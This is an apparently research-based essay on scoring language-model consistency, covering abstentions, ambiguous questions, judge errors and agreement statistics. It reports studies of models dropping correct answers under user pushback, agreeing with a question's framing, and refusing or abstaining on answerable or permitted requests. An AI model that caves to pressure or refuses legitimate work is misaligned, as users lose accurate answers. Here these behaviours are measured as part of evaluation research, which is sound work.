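# Abstention, ambiguity and underspecified questions in consistency scoring of language models

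## What does a consistency test infer, and when does the inference fail?

A consistency test asks a language model several related questions and compares the answers. The questions may be rewordings of one another, or they may be different questions whose answers have a known logical relation, such as whether a statement is true and whether its negation is true. The evaluator asks each question in a separate conversation so that the model cannot copy its previous reply. If the answers conflict, the evaluator takes this as a sign that the model has no stable belief on the matter. The test needs no answer key because it compares the model's answers only with one another, and it can reveal that a correct answer depended on how the question happened to be worded.

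Abstentions and underspecified questions make the inference less secure than it looks. Models often decline to answer or answer with reservations, and it is unclear whether "I don't know" should count as agreeing or disagreeing with another answer. Questions can also have more than one meaning, or a correct answer that changes over time.

### How the test works

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, worked with models that fill in a missing word. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For the network that first showed a television series, the model had to complete both "Seinfeld premiered on ..." and "Seinfeld originally aired on ...". A fact with n patterns gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patterns, and the score is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer:

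consistency = agreeing pairs ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Five wordings, for example, make ten pairs. If the model gives the same answer to four of the wordings and a different answer to the fifth, six pairs agree, so that one different answer lowers the score from 100% to 60%.

The best model in that study, BERT-large, scored 61% on consistency. Elazar and colleagues also tested a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact. It was perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time. So agreement alone is poor evidence of knowledge, and the interesting inferences come from disagreement.

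A second form of the test uses negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) pairs a question about whether a conclusion follows with a question about whether it does not follow. A consistent model must answer yes to one and no to the other. However, "Is it not correct that...?" encourages agreement, so a model that says yes to both questions may only be agreeing with the questioner. The benchmark therefore includes the more neutral pair "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?". Open questions have no single opposite answer, so *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) only checks whether the model repeats its original answer when the question is negated. A model fails if it names Lyon as a city in France and then names Lyon again as a city outside France.

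In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency and no standard way to measure it. Some authors never define the term, and some definitions contradict one another. Early studies compared answers word for word, while later ones compare their meaning. Most then average the results over pairs of answers.

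The choice of unit alone can change the consistency score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions in six wordings and found that around 70–85% of the questions got the same answer every time. The five-wording example above would score zero on this measure, since one differing answer makes the whole question count as inconsistent. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, grade each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compare the grades. If P(l) is the share of wordings that receive grade l, one of their measures is 1 − Σ P(l)², the chance that two wordings drawn at random get different grades. Two different wrong answers count as agreement under this measure.

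### From a clash to a missing belief

Suppose a model answers "Showtime" to one wording of a question and "HBO" to another. Even if "belief" means only a disposition to give the same answer however the question is worded, an evaluator needs five premises to conclude that the model lacks a stable belief.

1. The two wordings are equivalent: they ask for the same thing (or, in a negation test, for opposite things).
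2. Both responses commit to an answer.
3. Both answers concern the same reading of the question, that is, one definite interpretation with its people, things and scope fixed.
4. Both answers concern the same time.
5. The clash is not chance variation of the kind the model would show if it met the identical question twice.

The inference also requires that the answers can't both be true. Elazar and colleagues count two different cities as contradictory birthplaces for one person, but a city and its country as compatible.

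It is hard to ensure that paraphrases are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the paraphrases, discarded those too close to the original, and put the rest through two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators agreed with the result on 92 to 98% of some 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. The remaining 2 to 8% matter when the model under test is strong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's grade on the original wording differed from its majority grade across wordings for 2.7% of questions. When the researchers kept only paraphrases that a second, stronger judge also accepted, the figure fell to 1.4%. For the very small Qwen-3 0.6B, it changed only from 17.7% to 18.8%. The overall findings hold under the stricter filter, as Faghih and colleagues conclude, but faulty paraphrases may account for a good part of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent instability.

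The second premise fails whenever a model answers one wording with "Showtime" and the next with "I don't know". Elazar and colleagues prevented this by restricting the model to a list of possible answers, so it could not decline. A chatbot that answers freely can decline, and may do so often. In one experiment by Faghih and colleagues using SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, GPT-4o did not attempt 54% of the items.

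Ambiguity breaks the third premise. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of Georgia?", which can be correctly answered with Tbilisi for the country or Atlanta for the American state. A missing detail can cause a similar problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A model that silently assumes a 10 kg dog will answer 50 mg, and one that assumes a 20 kg dog will answer 100 mg. These answers look contradictory, but each is calculated correctly from the assumed weight.

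An example for the fourth premise is the question of how many countries belong to NATO. The answer was 31 after Finland joined in April 2023 and 32 after Sweden joined in March 2024. A model trained on texts from both periods can give either number, and each was correct when it was written.

The remaining possible cause of inconsistent answers is chance. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, usually picking each piece by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that, in theory, a model at temperature zero should always pick the most likely piece. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of a dozen set-ups in which models carried out long tasks with tools, and success rates varied between identical runs even at temperature zero. Small differences can grow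 over a long task, so short factual answers presumably vary less, but an evaluator cannot assume that they do not vary at all.

The remedy is to measure the noise by sampling the same prompt repeatedly. *Compared to What?* (2026) does this and tests whether changing the prompt moves the answers further than repetition does. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that grade other models' work, and finds that rewording the instructions lowers agreement below the level of plain repeats on all four tasks. On two of those tasks, the effect is no longer clearly large enough to matter once the analysis accounts for some of the models being closely related. So rewording has an effect of its own, but part of any raw disagreement rate is noise.

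### Responses that commit to no answer

An abstention is any response that doesn't commit to an answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three kinds of reason for abstaining: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. The table lists the kinds of response that complicate a consistency test, with example replies to the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?".

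| Response | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Reports that it lacks the knowledge or certainty to answer | "I don't know who voiced the snake." |
| Refusal | Declines because a policy or norm rules out answering | "I'm not permitted to discuss the cast." |
| Hedge | Favours an answer with less than full confidence | "Probably Sterling Holloway." |
| Clarifying question | Asks for the detail that would fix the answer | "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" |
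| Premise rejection | Disputes something the question takes for granted | "There is no snake in *The Jungle Book*." |
| Unusable output | Produces text from which the evaluator can extract no answer | A reply that breaks off in mid-sentence |

A hedge differs from these other responses because it favours a position, though with less confidence. Researchers draw the line between hedging and abstaining in different places. Wen and colleagues call it partial abstention when a model says that it cannot answer and then suggests what the answer might be, while Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer by expressing uncertainty or caveats.

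Premise rejection is awkward to score because it does not answer the question but does make a claim about the world, which can be false. Unlike "I don't know", it can also conflict with the answer to another wording. For example, "there is no snake" conflicts with an answer that names the snake's voice actor. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, distinguishes premise rejection from abstention. A model abstains if it admits it has no information about a recent product feature, but not if it asserts, without support, that the feature does not exist. If the question is answerable, the benchmark marks that denial as a wrong answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models give way when users push back, adds a second grading pass for a similar purpose, to separate models that withdraw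 their answer from models that respond to the framing of the pushback.

A model may give its answer in a form that the answer-extracting program (the parser) fails to recognise, so unusable output may reflect the evaluator's software more than the model. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) therefore treats a valid parser as a precondition for measuring refusals at all.

### Defects in the question

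An ambiguous question, such as the one about "the capital of Georgia", has wording that supports two or more distinct readings. An underspecified question, such as the one about the dog's dose, omits a detail needed to fix a single answer. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details deliberately removed, treats an underspecified request as unsolvable until somebody supplies the missing information, whereas each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a potentially complete answer.

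The boundary is not sharp, and usage varies. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use "underspecified" for both defects. Their category includes "what's the capital?", where the country is missing; a question about "the Giants", who may be a football or a baseball team; and a request for the "best" smartwatches, where the standard is unsettled. Their title question, from a widely used benchmark, leaves open which championship, what counts as rich, and when. The benchmark's recorded answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is reasonable if "the championship" means the second division of English football, where Leicester played in 2023–24. Huang and colleagues' classifier flagged between 16% and 53% of the items in four benchmarks as underspecified.

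A question with several correct answers may still have a clear meaning. Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece, so a model that names one and then the other has said nothing false. Elazar and colleagues excluded seven of their 38 kinds of fact from the consistency score for this reason. Lee and colleagues distinguish ambiguous questions from those that merely have several answers by calling a question ambiguous if some of its valid answers cannot all be true on a single interpretation, as with Tbilisi and Atlanta. "Rome" and "Italy" can both be correct answers to "Where is the Colosseum?" on a single interpretation, and so can two sensible answers to a question about how to organise a desk.

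*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) collects questions whose answers depend on when or where they are asked. For example, "What is the legal drinking age?" doesn't name a country, and the answer is 21 in the United States but 18 in Britain. This is also underspecification, but it deserves its own name because the omission is so easy to miss. The person who writes the question knows the date and the country and sees no need to state them.

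Whether a defect in a question shows up in the score also depends on the model. The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two valid answers, because Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?* that one model may know both films and another only one, so an ambiguous question can still leave the second model with only one answer to give. They find that larger, more capable models tend to know more of the valid answers. A defective question can therefore make the better-informed model look less consistent, since a model that knows only of Johansson will name her every time.

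### Contradictions and switches

A contradiction is a pair of committed answers to the same question, on the same reading, that cannot both be true. A switch occurs when the model answers one wording of a question and abstains on another, so it does not produce two incompatible claims. A switch shows that the model's behaviour depends on the wording, but the wording may affect only whether the model answers. If the model's confidence is close to the threshold for abstaining, a small change of phrasing could move it across that threshold without changing the answer it favours.

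Many scores run the two together. With the three grades that Faghih and colleagues use for factual questions, a move from "correct" to "not attempted" registers as disagreement, although the model has contradicted nothing. A move from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer, which is a contradiction, registers as agreement. (For mathematics they also report a version that treats different wrong numbers as different.)

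For example, suppose an evaluator asks which network first aired *Homeland*, and let A stand for Showtime and B for HBO.

| Wording | Response |
|---|---|
| Which network first aired *Homeland*? | A |
| On which network did *Homeland* premiere? | A |
| *Homeland* made its debut on what network? | "don't know" |
| What network originally broadcast *Homeland*? | B |

Suppose too that the wordings are equivalent, that the intended reading and date are clear, and that the model gives the same response whenever a wording is repeated. Four wordings make six pairs. One pair agrees (A with A), two are contradictions (each A with B), and three are switches, which pair "don't know" with each of the three committed answers. Reducing these responses to a single number requires deciding how to treat the switches, and the rules in use treat them differently.

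## What counts as an abstention, and how steadily do models abstain?

The "don't know" in the *Homeland* example is easy to recognise because it is the whole reply. Real replies are longer and less tidy, and an evaluator with thousands of them needs a rule for telling abstentions from answers. The rule matters more in a consistency test than in an ordinary one, because a single wrong label can make a model appear to switch when it didn't, or hide a real switch.

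### How evaluators label a response

The simplest rule searches for fixed phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of models that refuse requests they should accept, counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with an expression such as "sorry", "i cannot", "it's impossible", "no," or "it is not accurate". In a consistency test, the last two would wrongly flag as refusals answers such as "No, it was Showtime" and premise rejections such as "It is not accurate that the book has a snake".

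Expressions of sympathy can also be mistaken for refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical reply that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then gives advice. A search for "sorry" marks it as a refusal. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), which asked models to make yes-or-no decisions, the replies wrongly marked as refusals were ones that complained about the request and then complied. The researchers therefore looked for signs of an answer, such as "leaning towards yes", before looking for signs of refusal, because these replies usually contain both.

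Phrase lists also miss abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared a language model grader with a rule that looks for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one of the tested models, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the rule counted 1%. Most of the abstentions the grader counted were not announced at the start of the reply.

Evaluators can measure abstention without interpreting prose by adding an abstention option to multiple-choice questions and counting how often the model picks it. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this with 194 questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version lists the correct answer, so a model that abstains has done so falsely. The other replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, so a model that picks any answer has committed falsely. The question remains answerable in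 both versions, so a model that could answer it may still abstain on the second because the correct answer is missing.

The label on the option also affects what the choice means. *CLEAR* (2026) gave 17 models medical questions with an opt-out that read "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and found inconsistent shifts in behaviour. Unlike "I don't know", "None of the Above" is a claim about the listed answers, and that claim can be false.

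A judge model usually classifies each free-form reply as an abstention or not, given the question and the reply. The judge used by Kirichenko and colleagues applies their broad definition, which also includes replies that answer each reading of an ambiguous question and replies that correct a false premise and then answer the corrected question. If the question is "What is the capital of Georgia?", the reply "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the state" therefore counts as an abstention. This suits a benchmark that rewards caution but not a consistency test, because the reply contains two definite claims that the evaluator could compare with other answers.

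Judges also make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues checked theirs against human labels and found it right 88% of the time. If a judge errs independently on 12% of replies, and a model responds in the same way to two wordings, the judge will label the two replies differently with probability 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 21%. Each such pair will look like a switch. Errors on similar replies probably tend to go the same way, so the true figure should be lower, but an evaluator should measure it before reporting switches. The type of error also matters. GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy as the chosen judge, but it missed more real abstentions and raised fewer false alarms.

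Abstentions can also be confused with other replies that contain no usable answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) first used a single label for replies that were abstentions or invalid, and later split it. When Qwen3.5 had no documents, the combined label covered 16.4% of its replies. Only 2.0% of all replies stated that it could not answer. Another 3.4% gave no single answer, and 11.0% were technical failures, mostly replies that ran out of space.

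### Apparent withdrawals

Premise rejections can greatly inflate an abstention count. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026) tested eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on trivia questions from a pool of 568. After the model answered, a simulated user objected. The objections were plain, cited an authority, expressed distress or appealed to what other people think, and each kind had five versions. A judge model then graded the second reply as correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear.

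Many replies that the judge called retractions disputed the user's objection without withdrawing the original answer. For example, if the user said that the model's friends disagreed, the model might reply that it had no friends. The judge called this a retraction because it commits to no answer to the trivia question. When the study graded the retractions a second time, it classed between 50% (for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model) and 98.6% (for the smallest Qwen model) of each model's retractions as premise rejections.

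The wording of the objections explains much of this. The original version of each objection led to apparent withdrawals in 0.9% of cases, but three of the four new versions led to them in 25% to 30%. Those three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider, and without it the models tended to respond to the framing. An evaluator who treated the five versions as equivalent and skipped the second pass would have concluded that small changes in wording made the models abandon their answers.

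Counting withdrawals together with changed answers can reverse a finding. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, plain objections changed more correct answers to wrong ones than emotional objections did. When the researchers also counted apparent withdrawals, the total was higher for emotional objections, although that difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The "unclear" grade was also unreliable. In a check against human labels, 7 of the 12 replies graded "unclear" contained a plainly correct answer. All eight models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but the labelling problem does not depend on size.

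### Four meanings of abstention

Even a correct abstention label shows only that the model did not answer, not why. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) divides what researchers call abstention into four types by cause.

| Construct | When it occurs | Where an evaluator would score it |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion-theoretic "I don't know" | Consistent reasoning would otherwise force the system to make something up | Nowhere directly, since it is the formal object of a theorem |
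| Epistemic abstention | The model's calibrated confidence falls below a set level | In tests of knowledge that distinguish correct, wrong and abstained |
| Prescriptive or safety refusal | A policy rules out the natural answer | In safety tests, separately from capability |
| Partial or contextual answer | A full commitment is unwarranted, but the model has some information to give | An open problem for long or interactive replies |

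Ravikumar's proposal for reforming benchmarks scores only epistemic abstention, on the grounds that including safety refusals would confound a measure of capability. A consistency test needs the same separation. If a model names a chemical under one wording and cites a safety policy under another, the switch reflects which wordings trigger the policy, not what the model knows about chemistry.

The constructs are hard to tell apart because they differ in their causes, while labels are based on the text of the reply. "I can't say" fits at least two rows of the table. Asking the model for its reason may not help. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models why they had abstained on true-or-false logic problems that all had definite answers. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the reason given was that the problem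 was objectively unanswerable.

### Does a model decline twice in a row?

Before attributing a switch between answering and abstaining to a prompt's wording, an evaluator needs to know how often the model switches when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this for safety refusals, using 876 harmful prompts and four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. It ran each prompt 20 times on each model, with five random seeds (the starting points for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as refusing, complying or partly complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

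Part of this instability comes from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27.3% of prompts received more than one label under one judge and 32% under another. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds, and Larsen traces some of those changes to the judge alone.

The remaining instability is concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share a label. By that standard, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable and none of the self-harm prompts were. Models apparently respond more consistently where the policy is clear. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword, and only 15 concerned self-harm, so the contrast is only approximate.

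Abstentions for lack of an answer may be steadier. Ling and colleagues took logic problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and ran each three more times. The model chose "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of them. If each run had been an independent draw at the model's overall abstention rate, the figure would have been 8.2%, so the choice depends largely on the problem. For the other third of the problems, at least one run did not return "Unknown", even though the wording was the same.

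### What Zhao and colleagues measured

The most detailed measurements of how declining and answering vary together come from Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*. Their subject is the probing method, a procedure that a researcher applies to a model to decide whether it knows an answer. They tested six:

- reading off the probability that the model assigned to its answer;
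- asking the model for a confidence score;
- training a classifier on the model's internal activations;
- asking the model whether its answer was correct;
- asking whether it needed more information;
- adding a "none of the above" option.

They applied each method to multiple-choice questions in their original form and again after a change that should not affect what the model knows. They inserted spaces, added typing errors, shuffled the answer options or put a simple worked example before the question. In each run, the probe accepts the questions it classifies as ones the model can answer from what it knows, and rejects the others. Let A₁ and R₁ be the accepted and rejected questions in the first run, and A₂ and R₂ those in the second. The vertical bars below stand for the number of questions in a set.

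overlap of accepted questions = |A₁ ∩ A₂| ÷ |A₁ ∪ A₂|

overlap of rejected questions = |R₁ ∩ R₂| ÷ |R₁ ∪ R₂|

decision consistency = (|A₁ ∩ A₂| + |R₁ ∩ R₂|) ÷ number of questions

answer agreement = share of the questions in A₁ ∩ A₂ on which the model gives the same answer both times

When rejections are rare, a probe can score well on decision consistency while rejecting almost entirely different questions in each run. Suppose a probe rejects 5 questions out of 100 in each of two runs, but only one question is rejected both times. It accepts 91 questions in both runs and rejects one in both, so decision consistency is 92%. But nine different questions were rejected at least once, so the overlap of rejected questions is only 1/9, or 11%. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of the two overlaps as their main measure, since it is low whenever either overlap is low.

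Some of their results, all on the MMLU benchmark of academic questions, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Probe, model and change | Overlap of accepted | Overlap of rejected | Decision consistency | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, Mistral-7B, worked example added | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| "None of the above", Mistral-7B, spaces inserted | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
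| "Is your answer correct?", Llama-3.1-8B, spaces inserted | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| "Do you need more information?", Mistral-7B, worked example added | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

In the top row, the harmonic mean of the overlaps is 0.97, so the probe sorted the questions almost identically in both runs. But on the questions where the probe judged both times that the model knew the answer, the model gave the same answer only 68% of the time. In the third row, the answers hardly changed while the probe's judgments changed a good deal, so the stability of one is a poor guide to the stability of the other.

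Zhao and colleagues state that they are testing the probes and not the consistency of the models, so these figures are not rates at which models switch. With most of these methods, the model always answers, and the probe then determines whether it should have abstained. "None of the above" comes closest to a model's own abstention, because the model itself chooses the option.

Some of the instability comes from the probes. The confidence-score method needs a cut-off, which the researchers fit on a separate set of questions. This sometimes produced cut-offs as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01, which made the probe reject or accept nearly everything. Replacing the unreasonable values with 0.5 raised the main measure from 0.05 to 0.48 in one test with shuffled options. Two probes can also disagree when applied to the same model and questions, and in the worst case they agreed on only 7% of the questions.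 A deployed system that uses such a probe to decide when to decline will be unstable too.

### Format and framing

How often a model abstains can depend heavily on how the prompt offers the option. Ling and colleagues gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems that all had a definite answer, then repeated them with "Unknown" added as an option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary four-choice questions had little effect. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word had nearly the same effect as "Unknown" itself, and one model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

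When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option again, the models answered about 66% of the abstained problems correctly. Ling and colleagues infer that the models could solve problems they had declined. That is true of some, but random guessing would get 50% right. If a model can solve a share *k* of the problems and guesses on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, which makes *k* about 0.32. By this rough estimate, the option led the model to decline a problem it could solve in about one abstention out of three. In the others, abstaining may have been justified. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the correct answer, so they were not choosing it at random.

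Moon found a larger effect with short factual questions and 12 versions of small open models. The prompts told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated level. With the level at 75%, models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated level from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Two paraphrases of the same instruction gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

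Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect how often a model abstains. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open models a question together with documents that were on topic but did not contain the answer. In some conditions, the conversation already included a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier without any documents. When the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own confident statement, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points. When a user insisted on it and asked for confirmation, the abstention rate of gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points. The second result is harder to interpret because a model that declines to confirm a claim may only be declining to agree, and the study's rule can count that as an abstention.

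Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. With the confident statement present, it still abstained on 190 of them and repeated the wrong answer on 160, so its switches from abstaining to answering came mostly from the suggestion. An evaluator who wants switches to reflect wording alone therefore has to keep the answer format, the abstention instruction and the preceding conversation identical across wordings. Abstention rates from tests with different formats are not comparable.

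### Switches near a threshold

Suppose a model answers only if its confidence in its best answer exceeds 0.75. Its confidence in Showtime is 0.78 under one wording of the *Homeland* question, so it answers, and 0.72 under another, so it abstains. The evaluator records a switch, although the model's confidence has hardly changed and Showtime is still clearly its best answer. A fall from 0.98 to 0.78 would be more than three times as large but would produce no switch.

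The number of switches therefore depends heavily on how many questions lie near the threshold. Suppose rewording shifts confidence at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that two wordings fall on opposite sides of a 0.75 threshold is about 49% for a question with an average confidence of 0.76, but about 0.3% for one with an average of 0.90, even though the model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases. Rewording could also move the threshold without changing the confidence, which is one way to understand Moon's "I abstain" line.

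There is some evidence that models' confidence affects whether they abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining, to test whether confidence predicts abstention beyond the effects of question difficulty and topic. Moon, reviewing earlier work, reports that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, also causes it.

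But models do not reliably behave as if they had a fixed threshold and a settled confidence. In Moon's experiment, a model that had a settled confidence and followed the instruction would never decline a question at one stated confidence level and answer it at a higher one. The models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. They were also only about six percentage points more likely to answer when their reported confidence was above the stated level than when it was below. Moon allows that the stated level may have altered the models' confidence, and some of the reversals may be noise. A near miss at a threshold is a plausible explanation for a particular switch between answering and abstaining, but it needs checking.

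Even when repeated sampling has ruled out chance as the cause of a switch, the evaluator doesn't know which answer the model favours under the wording it declined. Repeating that wording with an instruction to give a best guess will often reveal it. If the model then answers Showtime, only whether it answered had changed, but if it repeatedly answers HBO, the abstention was hiding a contradiction. The guess needs several samples because a model with little confidence may name a different network each time, and the new instruction may itself affect the answer. The method doesn't help with premise rejections. A model that has denied there is a snake in *The Jungle Book* can be made to name a voice actor, but the name is little evidence of what it believes.

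## How should "don't know" count when another wording gets an answer?

The four replies about *Homeland* were Showtime, Showtime, "don't know" and HBO. They form six pairs: one agreement, two contradictions and three switches between an answer and "don't know". Evaluators score switches differently, so the same replies can get a consistency score of 17%, 33% or 67%.

For any set of replies, let G be the number of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice, K the number of contradictions, S the number of switches and Z the number of pairs in which the model abstains twice. Compatible answers, such as a city and its country, count as the same answer. The total number of pairs is N = G + K + S + Z. Three common rules differ only in how they treat S and Z.

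| Rule | Formula | A, A, "don't know", B | Four "don't know"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair that contains an abstention | G ÷ (G + K) | 1/3 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
| Treat abstention as one more answer | (G + Z) ÷ N | 1/6 | 1 |
| Count only contradictions | 1 − K ÷ N | 4/6 | 1 |

If the model never abstains, all three rules give the same score. If it does, the second and third scores differ by S ÷ N, the share of pairs that are switches (here 3/6). Those two rules differ only in whether they count a switch as a failure, and the right choice depends on what the evaluator means by a belief.

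### Dropping the pairs

An evaluator who drops pairs in which one wording gets "don't know" treats the abstention as missing data. On this view, the model's beliefs are whatever it asserts when it does answer. Dropping pairs works best when the missing answers have nothing to do with the question, as when a server fault cuts off a reply, because the remaining pairs are then a fair sample of all the pairs.

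Statisticians have studied the same problem in human raters, such as two doctors who diagnose the same patients but sometimes skip one. In a consistency test, each wording takes the place of a rater. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each rater used each category just as often but chose independently of the other.

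*Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2019) compares three versions of kappa for incomplete ratings. The first drops every case that lacks a rating. The second treats "missing" as a category of its own, so two missing ratings count as agreement. The third, proposed by the statistician Gwet, leaves incomplete cases out of Pₒ but includes their single ratings when estimating Pₑ.

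Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings. It says yes to both wordings of 40 questions, says no to both wordings of 30, and contradicts itself on 10, five in each direction. It abstains on one wording of 16, split evenly by which wording it abstains on and whether it answers the other yes or no, and on both wordings of the remaining 4. Kappa is 0.75 if the evaluator drops every question with an abstention, also 0.75 with Gwet's version, and 0.56 if abstention counts as a third answer.

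To test which version of kappa is most accurate, de Raadt and colleagues started with complete tables of 100 cases, whose kappa they knew, and deleted ratings. In some simulations they deleted ratings at random, and in others only from the first category. They produced 10,000 incomplete data sets for each condition, with deletion rates from 5% to 30%. Gwet's version and the version that drops incomplete cases had almost no bias when the deletions were random and only a small bias when they were not. The version with a "missing" category was often far off. With two rating categories it was always too low, and the error grew with the amount of missing data. De Raadt and colleagues recommend dropping the incomplete cases.

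That recommendation applies only in part to language models. In the simulations, the researchers created every gap by deleting a real rating, but a model that says "I don't know" may have no answer. The abstentions are also unlikely to be random. De Raadt points out in *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data* that even human raters may skip a case because the right category is missing or unclear. A model that abstains when its confidence is low will tend to skip the questions on which its answers would have conflicted.

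For example, suppose a model would give consistent answers to 95% of 70 easy questions and 50% of 30 hard ones, or 81.5% overall. If it abstains on 20 of the hard questions and the evaluator drops them, the score rises to 89.4%, although no answer has become more stable. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* warns that dropping incomplete cases often gives biased results. It also cites a survey of education and psychology journals in which 97% of the studies with evidence of missing data used some form of this method.

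A dispute over research funding in Italy shows that dropping ungraded cases can raise an agreement score. The national evaluation agency tested whether a formula based on citations and journal prestige gave articles the same grades as peer reviewers did. The formula gave no grade when its two indicators conflicted, and the agency left those articles out of the comparison. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, found that this had removed 1,602 of the 9,199 articles in the first experiment. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.34 without those articles and 0.23 when Baccini and colleagues included them with no credit for agreement. In a second experiment the figures were 0.26 and 0.21.

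Part of the fall is arithmetic, since an article without a grade can't count as an agreement. Economics did not use the formula. Each article took its journal's grade from the subject panel's own ranking, so none went ungraded, and in the first experiment kappa was 0.54 either way. In mathematics, where the formula left 31% of articles ungraded, kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.15. Baccini and colleagues also conjecture that the articles the formula could not grade were harder for the reviewers to judge. If so, the agency measured agreement on the easier cases. Applied to consistency tests, their stricter treatment gives another scoring rule, G ÷ N, under which A, A, "don't know", B scores 1/6 and four "don't know"s score 0.

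The choice of rule matters little when abstentions are rare, but an evaluator can't assume the same for a model that declines half the questions. In *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* (Danjuma, Al Shokri and colleagues, 2020), four clinicians judged 44 suspected drug reactions with two assessment tools. If one clinician called a case "unassessable" and another gave any verdict, the study classed this as extreme disagreement. Treating the "unassessable" ratings as missing data instead left overall agreement unchanged, at 0.64 for one tool and 0.39 for the other. Only 7% and 5% of the ratings were "unassessable".

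### Abstention as one more answer

The second rule treats not knowing as a definite state that the model should report every time. It makes the most sense for questions that nobody could answer. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models about the family relations of invented people and told them to reply "insufficient evidence" if they were uncertain. That was the only right response, so a model that gave it to all four wordings would deserve full marks for consistency. The rule also suits an evaluator who only wants to know whether two users who ask the same thing will get the same reply.

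Its weakness is that it gives contradictions and switches the same penalty. Compare two models:

- one replies A, A, B, B, which makes two agreeing pairs and four contradictions;
- the other replies A, A, "don't know", "don't know", which makes two agreeing pairs and four switches.

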